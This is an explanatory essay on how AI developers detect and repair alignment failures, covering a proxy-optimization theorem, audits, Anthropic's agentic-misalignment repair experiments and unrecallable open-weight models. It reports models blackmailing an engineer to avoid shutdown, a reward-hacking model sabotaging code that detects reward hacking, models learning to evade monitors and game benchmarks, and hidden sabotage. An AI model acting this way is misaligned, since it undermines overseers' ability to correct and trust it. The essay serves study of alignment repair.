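1. Pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. Formally, let U(s) be the true value of a state s, and let C(s) ≤ 0 mean that resources allow it. The states with C(s) ≤ 0 and U(s) ≥ u must then form a compact set (closed and bounded) for every u.
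2. At least one feature missing from the proxy can fall low enough to outweigh the gains in the others.

The first condition tends to hold when each further gain in a feature is worth less or takes more resources than the last. If both conditions hold, optimizing any fixed proxy that omits something the person values eventually makes the person worse off, whichever method the machine uses.

Now let the person inspect the world every δ days and either give the machine a new proxy or switch it off. The new proxy should contain the features with the highest sensitivity, defined as

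(∂U/∂sᵢ) / (∂C/∂sᵢ)

The sensitivity of feature i is roughly the value gained by devoting a little more of the limited resources to it. In the example it equals 1/(2sᵢ), so it starts at 0.5 for revenue and engagement and about 0.07 for diversity and well-being. The designers' proxy is therefore right at first. Beyond the best point, diversity and well-being have the higher sensitivity and should replace revenue and engagement in the proxy.

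Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that a proxy chosen this way is reliable near the current state, where any efficient gain in the proxy is also a true gain. If the machine moves at a speed below ε and is inspected at intervals of δ, it can travel at most εδ between inspections. As long as it stays within the reliable area, every round leaves the person better off.

In the example, the true value peaks 6.4 units from the start and falls back to its starting level of 16 after 12.9 units. If the machine moves one unit a day, designers who check weekly will find a true value of almost 20. If it moves two units a day, they will find about 14.5, which is below where it started. A developer that doubles its training speed therefore has to check twice as often to get the same protection.

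The guarantee also depends on several assumptions about the person and the machine:

- The person can see what has changed at each inspection.
- The person knows which features now matter most and can put them in the proxy.
- The machine is efficient, meaning that it lowers a neglected feature only as far as this helps the proxy.
- The machine adopts each new proxy completely and doesn't interfere with the inspections.

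Efficiency is essential because an inefficient machine might ruin a neglected feature for a tiny gain in the proxy, however soon the next inspection comes. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that in that worst case, the person does best to switch the machine off immediately and gain nothing.

### How well real training fits the theory

Developers have the most control over speed, since they can both train less between revisions and revise more often. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) lists Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's paper among several that discuss limiting optimization to protect against badly specified objectives. The drawback is that developers usually optimize harder to make their models more capable.

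The theory also assumes that the person knows everything they care about but can't fit all of it into the proxy. This assumption fits much less well. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, so it couldn't have known from its tests that agreeable answers were replacing honest ones. Developers often learn that the reward omitted a feature only after that feature has deteriorated.

Real models aren't always efficient in the theory's sense either. MacDiarmid and colleagues' cheating model did harm that had never earned it a reward. It also sabotaged code for detecting reward hacking, which is the kind of interference the theory rules out.

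The theory also assumes that a model switches to a new proxy at once, but a model can keep habits from earlier training, as Wolf and colleagues' policy did. The theorem is a good argument for revising a proxy early and often, but it offers little guidance on how to recover once revisions have come too late.

Some researchers doubt that correcting failures as they appear will be enough for more capable systems. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic (posting as evhub, 2025) called most current models "pretty well aligned" but wrote, "I remain very worried about alignment in the future."

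The philosopher Joe Carlsmith writes in *Giving AIs safe motivations* (2025) that developers need to prevent AI systems from going rogue "even in contexts where successful rogue behavior is a genuine option", meaning situations in which an AI could break free of human control if it tried. A developer can learn from failures in situations where failures do little harm, but the resulting good behavior has to carry over to the dangerous situations the first time. If it doesn't, the developer may have no chance to correct the AI again.

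This objection means that a good record with recoverable failures is weak evidence about failures that nobody could undo. It doesn't count against frequent revision for today's chatbots and coding agents, because developers have mostly been able to repair these systems' failures afterwards.

### Noticing takes time

Suppose a developer takes 30 days to notice a flaw and 2 days to repair it. Halving the repair time would shorten the total from 32 days to 31, or about 3%, while halving the time to notice would shorten it to 17 days, or about 47%.

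Faster repair removes a larger share of the total delay when a developer notices flaws quickly. If noticing takes one day and repair takes two, halving the repair time cuts the total from three days to two. The Avalon-M1 team is closer to this situation, at least for exploits that its audits could recognize.

Before release, a developer must rely on its own tests to find flaws. Goodfire's *On Optimism for Interpretability* points out that GPT-4o's flattery came to light only through users' reports, even though OpenAI had tested the model. Goodfire sells tools for examining models' internals, so it has an interest in finding ordinary tests inadequate, but OpenAI says the same in its own account of the episode.

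Developers can make their tests more like real use. A research digest, *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of May and June*, reports that replaying real conversations measures a model's misbehavior more accurately. It also reports that models trained on data that included descriptions of how developers monitor or test models learned to evade the monitors and to appear safer on benchmarks. Publishing a test's details may therefore make it less useful for later models if those details end up in their training data.

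People still need to read records even when audits are automated. *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026* (2026) covers a study in which pre-release audits caught models that sabotaged their work openly, but automated agents working alone missed subtler sabotage. People had to review the transcripts to find it.

Noticing problems may also get harder as models improve. A developer that reads a model's written reasoning can catch only the plans the model writes down. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Lindsey's team at Anthropic is therefore working more on methods that inspect a model's internal activity directly.

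### From a known flaw to a repaired model

After a developer notices a flaw, it still has to find the cause. Anthropic's work on what it calls agentic misalignment shows how long this can take even when one company controls every step. In tests using fictional scenarios, Claude 4 and other companies' models sometimes took seriously harmful actions to achieve a goal, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down.

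Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, considered whether Anthropic's safety training might have rewarded such behavior by mistake, whether other training might have encouraged it, and whether the safety training might have left a gap. They settled mainly on the third explanation. Nearly all of the safety training had consisted of ordinary chats, while in the tests the model acted on its own with tools such as email. They think that, without relevant training, Claude treated the test as the start of a dramatic story and acted as AIs in such stories often do.

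Kutasov and colleagues describe what has become Anthropic's standard process for a problem like this:

1. Identify likely causes.
2. Run experiments to test them, for example by training with and without a suspect environment.
3. Try out solutions, and check them on a test unlike the training data.
4. Use the best ones in a large training run, and watch for unexpected effects.

Claude 4 came out in May 2025, and Opus 4.5, the first Claude model with the broader remedy, came out in November. The correction took at least six months from release to release. Anthropic needed time to work out what would help and to train another model, but it didn't need anyone else's permission.

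AI agents can now do some of this work much faster. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 try to reduce ten kinds of failure, including deception and sycophancy. The agents searched the literature, proposed a training method and tested it, with about 30 minutes of training per attempt on a single processor. The best methods reduced all ten failures and also worked on a benchmark the agents hadn't used and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Twenty-eight experienced researchers, with up to eight hours each, didn't do as well.

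Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026) gives the example of privacy violations, which existing benchmarks can measure in three ways. The agents need such measurements to tell whether an attempt has worked, so they speed up the repair of failures that researchers already know how to measure, but they don't shorten the 30 days in the example above.

While a corrected model is in training, the developer can give the current one new instructions, as OpenAI did to curb GPT-4o's flattery and GPT-5.5's talk of goblins. It can also add a filter that blocks harmful requests or answers, much like a web application firewall.

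Cost has limited how thoroughly developers can filter, because a second AI model may have to process everything the first one receives and writes. According to the January digest, developers can get fewer errors at a much lower cost by combining such a filter with a probe, a small detector that monitors the main model's internal activity. These filters mainly guard against misuse. They are less effective against a habit such as flattery, which is spread across many answers that each look harmless.

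### Whether a fix carries over

A software patch may be incomplete, as Microsoft's first SharePoint patches were, but a correct one fixes the vulnerability on every machine that runs it. Training changes a model's behavior less predictably, and a model may stop misbehaving in the situations covered by the corrective training but continue in others.

Kutasov and colleagues first tried the obvious fix for agentic misalignment. They generated thousands of dilemmas similar to the tests and trained Claude Sonnet 4 on examples of an AI refusing to do harm. This helped surprisingly little. They then tried examples in which the AI also reasoned about its values, and finally examples in which a person faces the dilemma and the AI gives advice. The table shows how often the model chose to do harm, averaged over tests of blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

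| Added training data | Size in tokens | Harmful choices |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Refusals in similar dilemmas | 30 million | 15% |
| Refusals with ethical reasoning | about 30 million | 3% |
| More refusals with ethical reasoning | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to people facing dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The last two rows look equally good, but the model trained on advice did better in a separate automated audit covering many other kinds of misbehavior. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model, showed the same pattern. It had trained on dilemmas resembling the tests and its blackmail rate was close to zero, but it misbehaved far more often than Opus 4.5 in situations unlike its training.

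A narrow repair can be worse than it looks, because the developer loses a test that used to reveal the problem. Kutasov and colleagues warn that such repairs "reduce our ability to detect misalignment" while leaving most of it in place. But they think training directly on the problem is reasonable for a specific weakness, such as one known trick for getting around a model's safeguards.

Other remedies carried over better to situations unlike the training material. Anthropic trained models on stories about AIs behaving well and on documents about its constitution, which describes how it wants Claude to behave. In one experiment, this cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the documents looked nothing like the test. The improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning. Adding tool descriptions to ordinary chat training also helped, even though the model never needed the tools.

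These experiments used older and mostly smaller models, and Kutasov and colleagues don't have systematic evidence about larger ones. They also don't claim that the methods would stop a model from learning to reward hack in environments that encourage it, so a developer still has to repair those environments.

In December 2026 Lindsey was more pessimistic, writing that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. The May results are consistent with this, since they came from searching for the exceptions. Lindsey's assessment suggests that seven months later, Anthropic still couldn't count on a repair to carry over to other contexts.

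One reason may be that the effect of a repair depends on earlier training. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) gave models different documents about how they should behave, then put them through identical alignment training. The models could end up with different values. In another study, covered by the January digest, adding documents about well-behaved AIs at a similar middle stage of training cut misaligned behavior from 45% to 9%. The same study found that discussion of AI in the earliest training data made misalignment worse.

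The best place for a correction may therefore be early in training, where changes take the most work. A developer can change a reward at the end of training in hours or days, but has to build the model again to change the first stage.

### Models that nobody can recall

A developer that hosts a model can replace it on its own servers, and everyone's next request goes to the new one. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, for anyone to download. The developer can publish a corrected version later, but it can't change or withdraw the copies people already have.

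In November 2026, the Republican chairmen of two US House committees, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, published a report on American companies that use Chinese open-weight models. Their examples are Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes Cursor. The companies used the models for customer assistance, coding and taking inventory, according to *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026).

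The House Homeland Security Committee's report (2026) describes how a company can download a model, adapt it, rename it and build it into a product that another company then uses. Each copy keeps the original's training and behavior, but nothing about the product has to identify the original model. A company may therefore not know that a flaw in the original affects its own software. Router owners have the same problem with old code libraries in their firmware.

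The chairmen compare these models to telecoms equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. Another House committee warned about that equipment in 2012, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion program to replace it. Smalley reports the chairmen's warning that removing the models could also take years and cost billions. The comparison probably overstates the work for a single company, since replacing a model doesn't require installing new equipment on towers. The report itself says that replacing models derived from a downloaded one can take months. Its argument that such models are harder to find than a piece of equipment is more convincing.

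The developer of a downloaded model also can't rely on temporary fixes, because whoever runs the copy writes its instructions and decides whether to use a filter. For a few thousand dollars in computing, according to the report, that person can also remove the safeguards trained into the model.

A company that uses a Chinese model may have trouble getting a corrected version. New licenses require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and the Chinese government has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to the most advanced models. The company could then be left with an old version, like the owner of a router that its maker has stopped supporting. Unlike most router owners, it could retrain the model itself if it has the staff and data.

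The chairmen want companies to keep an AI bill of materials, a list of the models inside their products. This would help a company find a flawed model, but the company would still have to replace it. They also recommend an American program to build open-weight models. That might address their concerns about Chinese influence, but the developer of an American model couldn't recall it either once people had downloaded it.

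Downloading a model protects a company from unwanted changes, because the company decides when to update its copy and can test the new version first. With ChatGPT, OpenAI decided when users got the update that made the chatbot more flattering.

### Customers who keep the old version

Hosted models can also stay in use after a better version comes out, because developers let business customers choose a particular dated version. A customer may have spent months adjusting its instructions to the model and checking the results, and a new version could disrupt that work even if it is better overall. Chrome's Extended Stable channel serves organizations with similar concerns.

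The developer can force customers to switch to the new version by shutting down the old one, but it usually gives them notice first. Anthropic's policy has been to give at least 60 days' notice before retiring a publicly released model. If the developer in the earlier example announced the retirement as soon as it had a repaired model, a customer who waited until the last day to switch would get the fix 92 days after the flaw appeared, instead of 32. Halving the repair time would then shorten the 92-day delay by one day.

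Ordinary users can resist a replacement too. When OpenAI introduced GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many people complained that they missed the older model, and within days OpenAI restored it for paying users. OpenAI didn't retire it from ChatGPT until February 2026, but could have withdrawn it sooner, so the delay was a commercial decision.
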